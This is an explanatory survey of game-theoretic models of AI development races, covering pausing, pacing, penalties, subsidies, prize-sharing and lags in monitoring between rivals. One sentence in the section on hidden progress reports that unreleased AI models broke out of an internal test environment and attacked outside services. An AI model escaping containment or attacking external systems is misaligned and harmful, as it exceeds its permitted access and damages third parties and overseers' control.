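The game between A and B at the start was a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both do better if neither races than if both do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats this structure as central to the argument that a country should race, and disputes that argument. It argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race and that the advantage of winning may be smaller than supporters of racing expect.

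The size of the disaster can also change the game. In the model in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, nothing happens if neither side builds superintelligence. A side that builds alone wins W with probability 1 − q and causes a disaster that costs it D with probability q. Building against a rival that holds back is therefore worth (1 − q)W − qD. This is negative if

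q > W/(W + D).

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, neither side wants to build alone once the probability of disaster exceeds 10 percent. If disaster is 99 times as bad, that threshold falls to 1 percent. Below the threshold, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if both sides prefer a joint pause to a joint race. Above it, the game is a stag hunt, in which each side does best by matching the other's choice to build or hold back. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they don't trust each other.

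How bad it is to lose doesn't affect the limit, because neither side loses if both hold back. Losing matters only if the rival builds, and in that case joining the race is always better than holding back. The essay assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so disaster is equally likely whether one side builds or both do. If the loser's AI could also cause a disaster, joining would add to the danger, and holding back could be better even against a rival that builds.

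*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* extends the argument to two unequal states, a front-runner and a laggard. Each can pause, which carries no risk, or race. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent risk of losing control of the AI. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If either state loses control, both lose C, which can be greater than 1.

The chance of winning depends on capability through the same kind of contest function as in Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's work, so luck also matters. In the main case, where the decisiveness of the race is 10, two equally capable states that make the same choice each win half the time. If one is ahead by 0.1, it wins 73 percent of the time. Racing against a rival that pauses adds 0.15 to a state's score. This raises the front-runner's chance of winning from 73 to 92 percent, and the laggard's from 27 to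 62 percent.

Suppose the winner takes everything, so W is 1. Let L be a state's chance of losing when both states make the same choice. Comparing its expected payoffs from pausing and racing shows that pausing is its best choice

- against a rival that pauses, if C is at least 5.18L − 1
- against a rival that races, if C is at least 19.7L − 1.

Both limits are lower for the front-runner, which has less to gain from extra speed. The table shows how large C must be before each state prefers to pause.

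| Front-runner's lead | Front-runner, if laggard pauses | Front-runner, if laggard races | Laggard, if front-runner pauses | Laggard, if front-runner races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| 0.3 | any C | any C | 3.9 | 17.8 |

With a lead of 0.1 and C equal to 3, the expected payoffs are as follows.

| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
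| **Front-runner pauses** | front-runner 0.73, laggard 0.27 | front-runner 0.10, laggard 0.25 |
| **Front-runner races** | front-runner 0.37, laggard −0.34 | front-runner 0.17, laggard −0.22 |

If the laggard pauses, the front-runner gets 0.73 by pausing and 0.37 by racing. If the front-runner pauses, the laggard gets 0.27 by pausing and 0.25 by racing. But if either state races, the other does better by racing too. A joint pause and a joint race are therefore both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do. The probability of disaster is zero if both pause and 15 percent if both race.

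At the same lead, both states race if C is below 2.8. If C is above 4.3, the front-runner pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then prefers to pause too. The states need trust only when C is between these values. With a lead of 0.3, the front-runner always pauses, but the laggard races alone if C is below 3.9. The laggard then wins about 18 percent of the time, so the disaster probability is about 2.7 percent.

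Pausing becomes attractive at a lower C when the winner's advantage is smaller or luck matters more. For equally capable states, doubling the importance of luck lowers the C at which a joint pause becomes possible from 1.6 to 0.8, and the C at which it becomes the only outcome from 8.9 to 2.2.

These figures depend on optimistic assumptions about a pause. After both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, with no risk and no loss from the delay, so a joint pause is worth a total of 1 to the two states even when the winner takes everything. If both instead got nothing while the pause lasted, as in the LessWrong essay, a state certain to win by racing alone would expect 0.85 − 0.15C from breaking the pause. At C = 3 this is 0.40, so it would race. The joint pause would hold only if C were above about 5.7.

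*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* also argues that governments' estimates of C are rising, and cites open letters, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. This is good evidence that more people are worried, but it doesn't show that any government considers a loss of control three or six times as bad as winning is good, which the model requires.

### Why a worse disaster may not stop anyone

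Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that the size of the disaster does not affect when rivals deploy AGI. He notes that the race between the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of extinction, which he considers consistent with this result. In an earlier RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, a sufficiently severe disaster could make joint restraint stable. Tan replies that their players decide whether to start racing, while his decide when to deploy in a race already under way.

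In Tan's model, AGI is worth V, and V changes over time. Deploying it costs the leader I. It works safely with probability π, and otherwise each player loses D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

- leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: −(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is therefore better whenever πV exceeds I, but the leader's total payoff is positive only when πV exceeds I + (1 − π)D. Tan calls the values of V between these two points the "suicide region", because rivals deploy there although even the leader expects a loss.

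With invented numbers, suppose π is 0.8 and I is 10. The table shows how high V must be before each decision-maker deploys.

| | D = 100 | D = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals who fear being second | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| A player that deploys only if it expects a gain | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| A planner who counts both players' losses | 62.5 | 112.5 |

At V = 20 and D = 100, the leader expects to lose 14 and the follower 20. Both would prefer that nobody deployed, but each would rather lead than follow. Doubling D makes the suicide region twice as wide, and the rivals still deploy at 12.5. (Tan's formula for the width of the region subtracts the higher threshold from the lower one, so it has the wrong sign, but his conclusion is correct.)

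The two models differ in what happens to a player that holds back and loses. In the moratorium model, a state that loses to a pausing rival is safe, so a joint pause removes the danger. In Tan's model, someone always deploys and the follower faces the same risk as the leader, so holding back protects nobody. Tan compares this with a nuclear standoff. If a country can stay safe by not striking first, the follower's payoff is zero, so the disaster no longer cancels out and a larger D deters an attack. With the numbers above, the threshold would be 37.5 instead of 12.5.

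The follower's risk is the same as the leader's only if the rival would deploy at the same moment with equally unsafe technology. But Tan also assumes that safety improves with time, with π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is time spent on safety research and λ is the rate of learning. If λ is 0.2 a year, π is about 0.8 after eight years and 0.91 after twelve. Suppose a player that held back in year eight could expect its rival to wait until year twelve. Its expected loss as a follower would then be about 9 instead of 20, less than the 14 it would lose by leading at V = 20. The cancellation therefore doesn't apply if one player's restraint delays the other.

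Overconfidence makes the problem worse. If a player believes that its own AGI is safer than its rival's, deploying first seems to protect everyone, and a larger D gives it more reason to hurry. For example, a player might put its own chance of success at 85 percent and its rival's at 80 percent. With D = 100, it deploys once V reaches 5.9, compared with 11.8 if it thought the rival just as safe. With D = 200, it deploys even if AGI is worth nothing to it. Both players can believe that their own AGI is safer, though at least one must be wrong. A minor AI disaster that made both more afraid would then make them deploy sooner, unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

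### Changing what the winner gets

Tan considers two ways of making rivals wait. In one, a regulator would require a developer to deposit money before deployment and would keep the money if the developer deployed without a safety certificate. If the expected penalty is equivalent to losing 2D in a disaster, rivals deploy at the planner's threshold. Tan admits that no developer could deposit twice the value of everything a global catastrophe would destroy, but a smaller deposit would still delay deployment somewhat.

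The other way is to share the prize. If the loser receives a share S of AGI's value, the threshold for deployment rises from I/π to I/((1 − 2S)π). With D = 100 in the example, a share of 40 percent raises it from 12.5 to 62.5, which is what the planner would choose. The necessary share stays below half however large D is. The winner could reach the same threshold by giving money to a cause that neither player values, but would have to give away 80 percent. Sharing with the loser takes half as much because it both lowers the value of winning and makes losing less bad.

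The windfall clause that Bova and colleagues studied usually falls between these cases, because both firms value the donations to some degree. Firms still have to be willing to sign it. If they promise the entire prize before anyone knows who is ahead, each firm expects a payoff of 1 − d, where d is again how bad a donation is as a fraction of a disaster. A firm gains by signing if this exceeds its expected payoff from racing without the clause. For two firms with enmity 0.5 and μ = 2, d must be below 0.42. For five firms, the limit rises to 0.67, because the race without a clause is more dangerous and each firm has less to lose by giving up its chance of the prize.

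A firm that already knows it is ahead may also want to sign. Suppose the leader would choose a safety level of 0.6 without a clause, and d is 0.5. If all the firms promise 57 percent of the prize, the runner-up no longer has enough reason to overtake, and the leader can choose total safety. Its expected payoff rises from 0.60 to 0.71 despite the donation. A leader far enough ahead to be completely safe without the clause would only lose by signing. Bova et al. have the clause take effect only if every competitor joins, so no firm can free-ride on the others.

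### Changing the price of computing power

Governments can also influence a race by taxing or subsidising computing power. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models players that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A player's chance of winning is its share of total performance. In the model's main version, every player can cause a disaster, whether it wins or loses.

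A player's performance is p = BX_p^β and its safety is s = AX_s^α p^(−θ), where X_p and X_s are the amounts of computing power used for each, and B and A measure how productive that computing power is. The exponents β and α determine how quickly performance and safety grow with computing power, and θ determines how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises. Safety is the odds against the player causing a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90 percent chance that the player causes none.

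When the players are identical, more expensive computing power makes the race safer if θ is greater than α/β, and more dangerous if θ is smaller. This is because doubling spending on both safety and performance multiplies s by 2^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and s starts at 9, which gives each player a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. If θ is 2, doubling all spending raises that chance to 14 percent, because the added performance increases the risk more than the added safety work reduces it. If θ is 0.5, the chance falls to 9 percent. A tax that reduces all spending therefore makes the race safer in the first case and more dangerous in the second.

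Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that restricting resources can backfire, but in their model this depends on the number of firms rather than on the technology, as it does for Jensen and his co-authors. Either effect could cancel the other. There is little evidence on how safety grows with computing power. Jensen and his co-authors cite research in which language models' helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as the models grew, but a chatbot that gives harmless answers is very different from a superintelligence that people can control.

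A large enough subsidy to a single developer can make disaster almost impossible. The developer's rivals can no longer compete, so it can spend its cheap computing power on safety. This works because the prize in the model is fixed. A developer that also valued higher performance for its own sake would not put all its advantage into safety.

Smaller subsidies can do harm. In one of Jensen and his co-authors' examples, one player is twice as productive as the other, and the government can halve the price of computing power for either or both. When performance makes safety much harder, the safest policy is to subsidise neither. If the government must subsidise one, it should pick the more productive player, because a larger lead reduces the pressure on that player to cut corners on safety.

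Subsidising the developer that worries most about disaster can also backfire. Its less worried rival cuts safety to keep up, and the careful developer may not be able to make up for the extra danger. For many parameter values, it is safer to subsidise the less worried developer, which is then under less pressure to cut safety, because the careful one is less inclined to sacrifice safety to keep up. If the less careful developer instead believes that safety is trivially easy, it is better to subsidise its rival, provided that only the winner can cause a disaster. Jensen and colleagues could not solve the model with algebra, so they checked these results by computing equilibria for many combinations of parameters. There may be exceptions among the values they did not try.

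## Can rivals who watch each other slow down without an enforcer?

*Racing to Ruin* opens with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, then the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said he thought he would. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to pace AI development. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him the same day (Murphy 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*).

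None of these statements was binding. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026), it was unclear how far the companies would go in limiting themselves. The think tank IFP considers "pacing" a vague term that could cover many policies. In the models below, it means developing AI no faster than safety knowledge advances.

If developers choose their speed only once, a promise to slow down matters only as far as the rival believes it. But if they can adjust their speed at any time, each can slow down on the condition that the other does, and speed up again if it doesn't. The threat of a renewed race might then replace an enforcer. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out when that threat is enough.

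### Racing ahead of safety

Two firms each see the other's capability and choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) at every moment. The frontier is the higher of the two capabilities. A safety threshold, which represents what people know how to handle safely, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. The hazard rate of a disaster is zero while the frontier is at or below the threshold. While the frontier is above the threshold, the hazard rate is positive and either stays constant or rises with the gap between them. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.

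Until then, a firm with capability A₁ facing a rival with capability A₂ earns profit at the rate

exp(αA₁ − βA₂), with α greater than β.

A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own progress and falls at rate β with its rival's. If both advance equally, each firm's profit rises at rate α − β. Development costs nothing, and firms discount future profits at rate r.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. The racing strategy is to always go at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, firms that are level with each other race up to the safety threshold and then advance with it at speed g. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until it catches up. A firm that has fallen behind races to draw level, while the leader decides how far to go before waiting for the other firm.

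Suppose both firms are exactly on the threshold and the hazard rate above it is a constant, λ. Measured against current profit, racing together forever is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) to each firm, and pacing together forever is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)). Pacing is worth more if

λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth that the firms give up by slowing down together.

A firm slightly ahead of a rival that never slows down can avoid the danger, for as long as it stays ahead, by keeping to the threshold. But its capability then grows more slowly, while the rival's grows at full speed either way, so the leader gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. Slowing down is worthwhile only if λ is greater than (1 − g)α.

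These two cutoffs divide the possible hazards into three regions:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium of this kind has level firms pacing forever.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

If the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing as valuable as it is under the rising one.

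As an example, let α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. If the unit of time is a decade, a firm's own racing raises its profit by about 20 percent a year, a racing rival lowers it by about 10 percent a year, and firms discount the future by about 30 percent a year. The payoffs in the table are in decades of current profit. The fourth column shows what keeping to the threshold would be worth to a leader if its rival raced but never overtook it. If that is higher than the value of racing, the leader gains by holding back for at least a short time.

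| Hazard per decade | Both pace | Both race | Leader holds back, rival races | Equilibrium | Disaster within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.333 | racing | 26% |
| 0.8 | 0.400 | 0.357 | 0.333 | either | 0% or 55% |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.333 | pacing | 0% |

The most dangerous technology in the table leads to the safest outcome. Greater danger encourages restraint here because a leader can remove the hazard by staying on the threshold. In Tan's model, the follower faces the same risk as the leader whatever the follower does, so the prospect of a worse disaster does not deter anyone.

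With a hazard of 0.3, each firm gets 0.435 if both race and 0.400 if both pace. They therefore race because they prefer it, not because they distrust each other, and they would turn down an agreement to pace even if somebody offered to enforce it.

With a hazard of 0.8, both firms prefer pacing but may still race, as in the stag hunt. A firm does better by racing if it expects its rival to race whatever happens, but better by pacing if it expects its rival to pace and to answer a sprint with a sprint. Public statements like those of September 2026 could matter most around this hazard level, because they may change what each company expects of the others. With a hazard of 0.3, neither firm would want to keep a promise to pace.

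A cruder threat can also sustain pacing in the middle region. Each firm paces until either one races, and then both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that this threat works exactly when joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing, which gives the same lower cutoff. So at a hazard of 0.3, even the harshest threat available cannot sustain permanent pacing.

The result for the highest hazards depends on a strict definition of equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh require each strategy to be a firm's best choice from every position, including those the firms would never reach. If two firms are level and one races on, the other can't reduce the danger by slowing down, because the racing firm sets the frontier. Racing fails as an equilibrium at a hazard of 1.2 only because a firm with a lead would hold back. Under the looser definition of a Nash equilibrium, two level firms could still race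 each other to disaster at any hazard.

Whether firms pause also depends on how far safety lags behind capabilities at the start. With a hazard of 0.8, evenly matched firms that are already above the threshold will pause only if safety can catch up within about a year. With a hazard of 1.2, they will wait almost two years. If safety is further behind than that, they race even under the pacing strategy, since a long pause means years of danger and no growth. An agreement to pace is therefore easier to keep if the firms make it before capabilities are far ahead of safety.

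Firms can also cooperate without being safe. Fudenberg and Koh find that in part of the middle region, if firms are patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which both earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing.

### Safer technology and more reckless rivals

Rivals give up less by pacing when safety progress is faster. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the worked case, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.2 and 0.4. A hazard of 0.3 then allows pacing, and a hazard of 0.8 rules out the racing strategy.

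Making it less dangerous to exceed the threshold has the opposite effect. With g at 0.5 and a hazard of 0.6, the firms can pace with no risk. If researchers cut the hazard to 0.4, pacing breaks down and the probability of disaster over ten years rises to 33 percent. Whether safety research helps in this model depends on whether it lets firms go further safely or only makes exceeding the threshold less dangerous.

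However, faster safety progress doesn't always end racing. Suppose the hazard is proportional to the distance above the threshold. If safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, racing firms pull away from the threshold very slowly, so they gain little by racing, but the hazard also rises slowly. With the same α, β and r, racing remains an equilibrium no matter how close g is to 1, as long as each unit of distance adds no more than about 4 to the hazard.

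Stafford and colleagues found a similar effect in their 2022 model of two states that can wait and learn. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and may move up a level at the end of each period. In any period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state at level 3 can deploy without risk of disaster. The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is enmity. A disaster gives both states −1.

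Suppose both states are at level 2 and plan to wait for the safe version. Each has an even chance of getting there first, so each expects −e/2. If one of them deploys the weaker version now, it ends the contest with probability q, and this includes a probability δ of disaster. Deploying saves it an expected qe/2 and costs it δ. Both therefore wait if

δ ≥ qe/2,

provided that the more powerful version is dangerous enough to be unattractive as well. With a 5 percent risk of disaster and a 50 percent chance of ending the contest, they wait if enmity is 0.2 or less. Neither needs a treaty, since each may well be the first to have a safe version.

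At an enmity of 0.3, however, the same states would deploy the weaker version. Now suppose that one state is at level 2 and the other at level 1, and that the most powerful version each can build has a 25 percent chance of causing a disaster. Both hold back while the gap lasts. If the laggard catches up before the leader reaches level 3, both deploy the weaker version. Under the model's rules, the overall disaster probability is about 4 percent. If engineers reduce the danger of the most powerful version from 25 to 15 percent, both states deploy it immediately, and the overall disaster probability rises to 16 percent. Even if engineers reduced the danger to 6 percent, the overall probability would still be higher than it was at 25 percent.

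Stafford et al. assume that the states settle on the safest equilibrium available. In their calculations, the best and worst equilibria differ most when the incentive to cut corners is moderate. In that case, each state holds back only if it expects its rival to do so, as in Fudenberg and Koh's middle region.

When enmity is high and the laggard's technology is fairly effective, the laggard gambles on deploying early. The danger falls if the laggard catches up, so the leader may have a reason to help it. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without an enforcer, because each side would lose something it values by breaking the pact.

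### Hidden progress

AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not see a sprint until it is well under way. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. The rival sees the capability only when it is deployed, which is also when it starts to affect profits and risk.

If one firm secretly races while the other paces, it builds up a lead of (1 − g)L before the rival can react. The rival then races as well, but it has no way to close the gap. With a hazard of 0.8 in the worked case, the secret racer's payoff is

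0.435 − 0.078e^(−2.3L).

With no lag this is 0.357, the same as for an open race. It rises with the lag and reaches 0.400, the value of pacing, when L is about 0.35, so firms can sustain pacing with any lag up to that length. The table gives the longest lag at which they can do so for several hazards, again with a decade as the unit of time.

| Hazard per decade | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
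|---|---|
| below 0.5 | none |
| 0.6 | 0.9 years |
| 0.7 | 2.0 years |
| 0.8 | 3.5 years |
| 0.9 | 6.1 years |
| 1.0 or more | any |

These lags seem long only because of the unit of time chosen. If everything in the model happened ten times as fast, with a year as the unit, the limit for a hazard of 0.8 would be about four months. Rivals therefore need to learn about each other's progress sooner when AI develops faster.

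Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company. Amodei's essay also called for permanent embedded evaluators. In this model, an evaluator helps only by shortening the lag, and it needs no power to stop anything.

The assumption that an internal model creates no risk before deployment is doubtful. In July 2026, according to IFP, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment and attacked outside services. If internal models are dangerous, a secret racer faces that danger before it earns any profit. That makes cheating less tempting, but it also means that a disaster could happen before the rival knows there is a race.

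This case for openness is compatible with the 2013 model, in which knowledge of capabilities usually adds to the danger, because the two models deal with different kinds of information. In the 2013 model, teams learn about capabilities before making a single choice, and nobody can respond if a team cuts safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn what a rival has been doing and can respond to it, so the information deters a sprint.

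Both effects could occur in the same race. A developer might be tempted to hurry if it learns that a competitor is close behind, but might hold back because the competitor would notice if it sped up. In principle, an evaluator could deter developers from speeding up, without tempting them much to hurry, by certifying that a developer has kept to the agreed pace without publishing how capable its models are. Neither model tests this arrangement.

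### When stopping is final

Fudenberg and Koh's firms can pause and resume whenever they like. In their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, each firm advances at a fixed speed until it stops, and can never restart. The danger is a step hazard, so it disappears once both firms have stopped.

If the firms see each other perfectly, the frontier never moves past the point where the hazard overtakes the proportional gain in a firm's own profit from further progress. Until then, a firm that is level with its rival wants to continue. Once the hazard is greater, a firm that stops knows that its rival will see this and have no reason to go on alone.

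The limit can still be far higher than is best for the firms themselves. In one example, two firms share a prize. Progress raises the value of the prize at a rate of 0.3, and a firm that is level with its rival also raises its own share at a rate of 0.5. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. The rivals may continue until the hazard reaches 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. If they could decide together when to stop, they would stop at 0.3, because taking share from each other gains them nothing overall.

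The cumulative hazard at the stopping point is the rise in the hazard divided by 0.4, so the disaster probability is 22 percent if the firms stop together at 0.3 and 78 percent if they race to the limit. In some equilibria the firms may stop short of the limit, but never before the point where a firm would stop if its rival had stayed at the start, which corresponds to a disaster probability of 44 percent. Perfect visibility prevents an endless race in this example, but rivalry still accounts for at least half of the danger in any equilibrium.

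An endless race can become an equilibrium if news of a stop arrives late. In another of the paper's examples, where the firms are patient and racing has poor prospects, the delay has to be very long. The hazard is constant, and a disaster takes one unit of time on average. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if news takes more than 15 units on average, which gives a rival less than about a 6 percent chance of noticing a stop before disaster strikes. If the delay is shorter, a firm gains by stopping first.

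Mistrust does more damage. Suppose each firm suspects that its rival may be a fanatic that will never stop. In the same example, with an average delay of 2 units, both firms race to certain disaster if each thinks the other is less than about 9 percent likely to be rational. Between 9 and 17 percent, rational firms may stop at once or never. Above 17 percent, an endless race between rational firms is still possible, but its maximum probability falls quickly as trust grows.

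Faster news about a rival's conduct can even make matters worse. If each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at 8 percent, two rational firms can stop together when news takes 3 units of time on average. If it takes only 1 unit, they can't, and disaster is certain. With quicker news, a firm risks less by racing until it has proof that the other has stopped, but if both firms wait for proof, neither stops. At half a unit, stopping first becomes worthwhile and restraint is possible again. Information about a rival's conduct is therefore not always safe either, and a small improvement in monitoring could do harm even when a large one would help.

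Greater danger does not always favour restraint. If the technology stays dangerous after both firms have stopped, and safety never catches up, a firm weighs its gain from further progress against the increase in danger, not the level of danger. A high but steady hazard then gives it no reason to stop. Raising the hazard by the same amount at every stage makes the race longer, because firms that expect a disaster anyway have less to lose. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms have a reason to pause because safety eventually catches up.

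### Other firms, safety research and the public

Fudenberg and Koh's models both have only two firms. When stopping is final, the argument for a limit extends to any number of firms, because each firm that stops can count on the others to follow. It is less clear how well pacing would work with more firms. If even one firm at the frontier refuses to slow down, the others can't lower the danger by slowing down themselves. Gan's common rule avoids this problem by binding every lab, but somebody has to enforce it. Among other measures, IFP recommends developing technology to verify what AI companies are doing and extending the American lead over foreign competitors.

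In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the safety threshold rises at a rate g that the firms cannot change, whether they race or pause, and everyone knows where the threshold is. Real developers disagree about what is safe, and they can speed up safety research. IFP's version of pacing would move people and computing power out of the riskiest automated AI research and into making AI safer or spreading its existing uses. If slowing down raised g this way, pacing would be more attractive than the model suggests. But each firm might leave the safety research to its rival, since both would benefit from it.

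The firms count only their own lost profits, which is enough to explain why they race in the worked case with a hazard of 0.3. Racing is worth 0.035 more to each firm than pacing, but the expected discounted loss from a disaster during the race includes about 9 percent of whatever the disaster would destroy besides profits. If each firm counted a public loss of more than about 0.38, or just under four years of its own current profit, both would prefer to pace. The public loss from a real catastrophe would be far larger. Charging the firms afterwards would not work, because the disaster in the model puts them out of business. They would have to pay beforehand, as with the deposits in Tan's model.

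## What happens in races of many rounds, and do people play them as predicted?

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model work out how a rival would answer every possible move. In evolutionary race models, teams instead try a policy, see how others are doing and copy teams that do better. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) applied this idea to a race of many rounds in *To regulate or not*, and researchers have since had people and language models play a version of that race.

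In the model, a project takes W rounds of careful work. Each round, a team plays either SAFE, which costs c and moves it forward one step, or UNSAFE, which costs nothing and moves it s steps, where s is greater than 1. A team that always plays UNSAFE therefore finishes in W/s rounds. The teams also sell products worth b per round in total, and the faster team gets the larger share. The first team to finish wins a prize, B, and teams that finish together split it.

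A team that plays UNSAFE in every round has probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The probability falls in proportion to the share of rounds in which it plays UNSAFE, so if p is 60 percent, a team that does so in half the rounds has a 30 percent chance of losing everything. Its rival loses nothing, whereas the disaster in most race models hits everyone. Inspectors may also catch an unsafe team in any round, and the team then earns nothing from that round's sales.

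Each team follows one of three policies: always play SAFE, always play UNSAFE, or start with SAFE and then copy its rival's previous move.

Evolutionary dynamics describe how common each policy becomes when successful ones spread by imitation. Han and colleagues simulate 100 teams that race in pairs. From time to time a team compares its average payoff with another team's, and copies that team's policy with probability

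1/(1 + e^(−βd)),

where d is how much more the other team earns and β measures how closely copying follows success. If β is zero, copying is a coin toss. If β is 0.1, a team that earns 10 more gets copied 73 percent of the time. Now and then a team tries a policy at random, so no policy disappears for good. The prediction is the share of time that the population spends on each policy in the long run.

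### Where does unsafe play spread?

The answer depends on the length of the race. In Han and colleagues' main example of a short race, the prize is 10,000 and the project takes 100 rounds, so the prize is worth 100 a round and sales only 4. Ignoring sales and costs, and counting in units of B/W, the average payoffs per round are

- two safe teams: 1/2 each
- an unsafe team against a safe one: s(1 − p) for the unsafe team and 0 for the safe one
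- two unsafe teams: s(1 − p)/2 each.

Two unsafe teams earn more than two safe ones if s(1 − p) is greater than 1, or equivalently if p is below 1 − 1/s.

Whether unsafe play spreads is a separate matter. In a large population, the policy that usually takes over is the one that earns more when half the teams follow each policy. A safe team then earns 1/4 on average, and an unsafe team earns 3s(1 − p)/4. Safe play therefore wins if

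p > 1 − 1/(3s).

Between the two limits, unsafe play spreads even though it leaves teams worse off. Suppose unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast and p is 60 percent. In an evenly split population, unsafe teams earn 0.45 and safe teams 0.25, so teams switch to UNSAFE. Once all have switched, each earns 0.30, compared with 0.50 if all had played safe.

| Speed of unsafe teams | Unsafe play is better for all teams | Unsafe play is harmful but spreads | Safe play wins unaided | Safe play wins unaided with five teams per race |
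|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | below 9% | 9–70% | above 70% | above 92% |
| 1.5 | below 33% | 33–78% | above 78% | above 94% |
| 3 | below 67% | 67–89% | above 89% | above 97% |

At a speed of 1.5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when p is between 33 and 67 percent. When p is above 67 percent, it is a stag hunt, so a team would choose to be safe if it were certain its rival would be. But until p reaches 78 percent, the population still drifts towards unsafe play, because a team that may meet either a safe or an unsafe rival earns more by being unsafe.

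The conditional policy makes no difference in a short race. A team that starts with SAFE against an unsafe rival falls half a step behind in the first round and never catches up, so it loses the prize just as a team that is always safe would.

With N teams in each race, safe play wins if p is above 1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. Adding teams raises this threshold but doesn't change the limit below which unsafe play is better for all the teams, so it only widens the harmful range. One unsafe team can take the whole prize from any number of safe ones, and a larger group is more likely to contain one. Polborn found that extra rivals have the opposite effect, but in his model a careless player can suffer the disaster without winning anything.

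The range in which unsafe play is better for everyone comes entirely from counting payoffs per round. A team that finishes in two thirds of the time earns the prize at 1.5 times the rate, which assumes that another equally valuable race always follows. That assumption may suit a company that releases one product after another, but not a single race to build superintelligence. If we count payoffs per race instead, s drops out of both formulas. Unsafe play is then harmful at any p above zero, yet it still spreads for p up to 67 percent.

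### When does regulation help, and when does it hurt?

Han and colleagues recommend regulating a short race only in the middle range, because teams above it choose to be safe anyway and enforcing safety below it would make every team poorer. In *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*, an article for general readers in The Conversation, some of these researchers point out that there are hundreds of AI races, some for marketing software and others for military hardware, so a rule that suits one could be wrong for another.

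Han and colleagues suggest controlling the speed of development, but in the model a partial limit achieves little. As the speed advantage shrinks towards nothing, the value of p above which safe play wins falls only to 67 percent, because even the slightest lead still takes the whole prize. At a p of 60 percent, a regulator would have to remove the advantage completely for safe play to win. Ordinary inspections don't work either, since a team that is caught loses only one round's sales, or at worst its later sales too. The penalty has to put the prize at risk. With a speed of 1.5 and a p of 60 percent, safe play would win if unsafe teams had at least a 44 percent chance of disqualification, even if nobody else then received their prize.

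In a long race, the prize is so distant that only sales matter. With Han and colleagues' values of b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, and with inspectors catching half of all unsafe rounds, a safe team earns 1.4 a round against an evenly split population and an unsafe team earns 1.35(1 − p). Safe play therefore spreads even if p, the risk of a setback, is zero. But two unsafe teams would earn 1.5(1 − p) each and two safe teams only 1, so if p is below one third, the teams would be better off if both took risks. Han and colleagues therefore recommend less monitoring in such cases, to encourage innovation.

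This advice depends heavily on the model's measure of welfare, which is the average payoff of the teams. The measure leaves out customers and bystanders, although protecting them is the usual reason for inspections. Safety is also very expensive in the example, where two safe teams spend half their sales income on it. Without inspections, unsafe play is better for the teams whenever p is below 2c/b, which is 50 percent here. If safety cost 0.2 a round instead of 1, the limit would be 10 percent.

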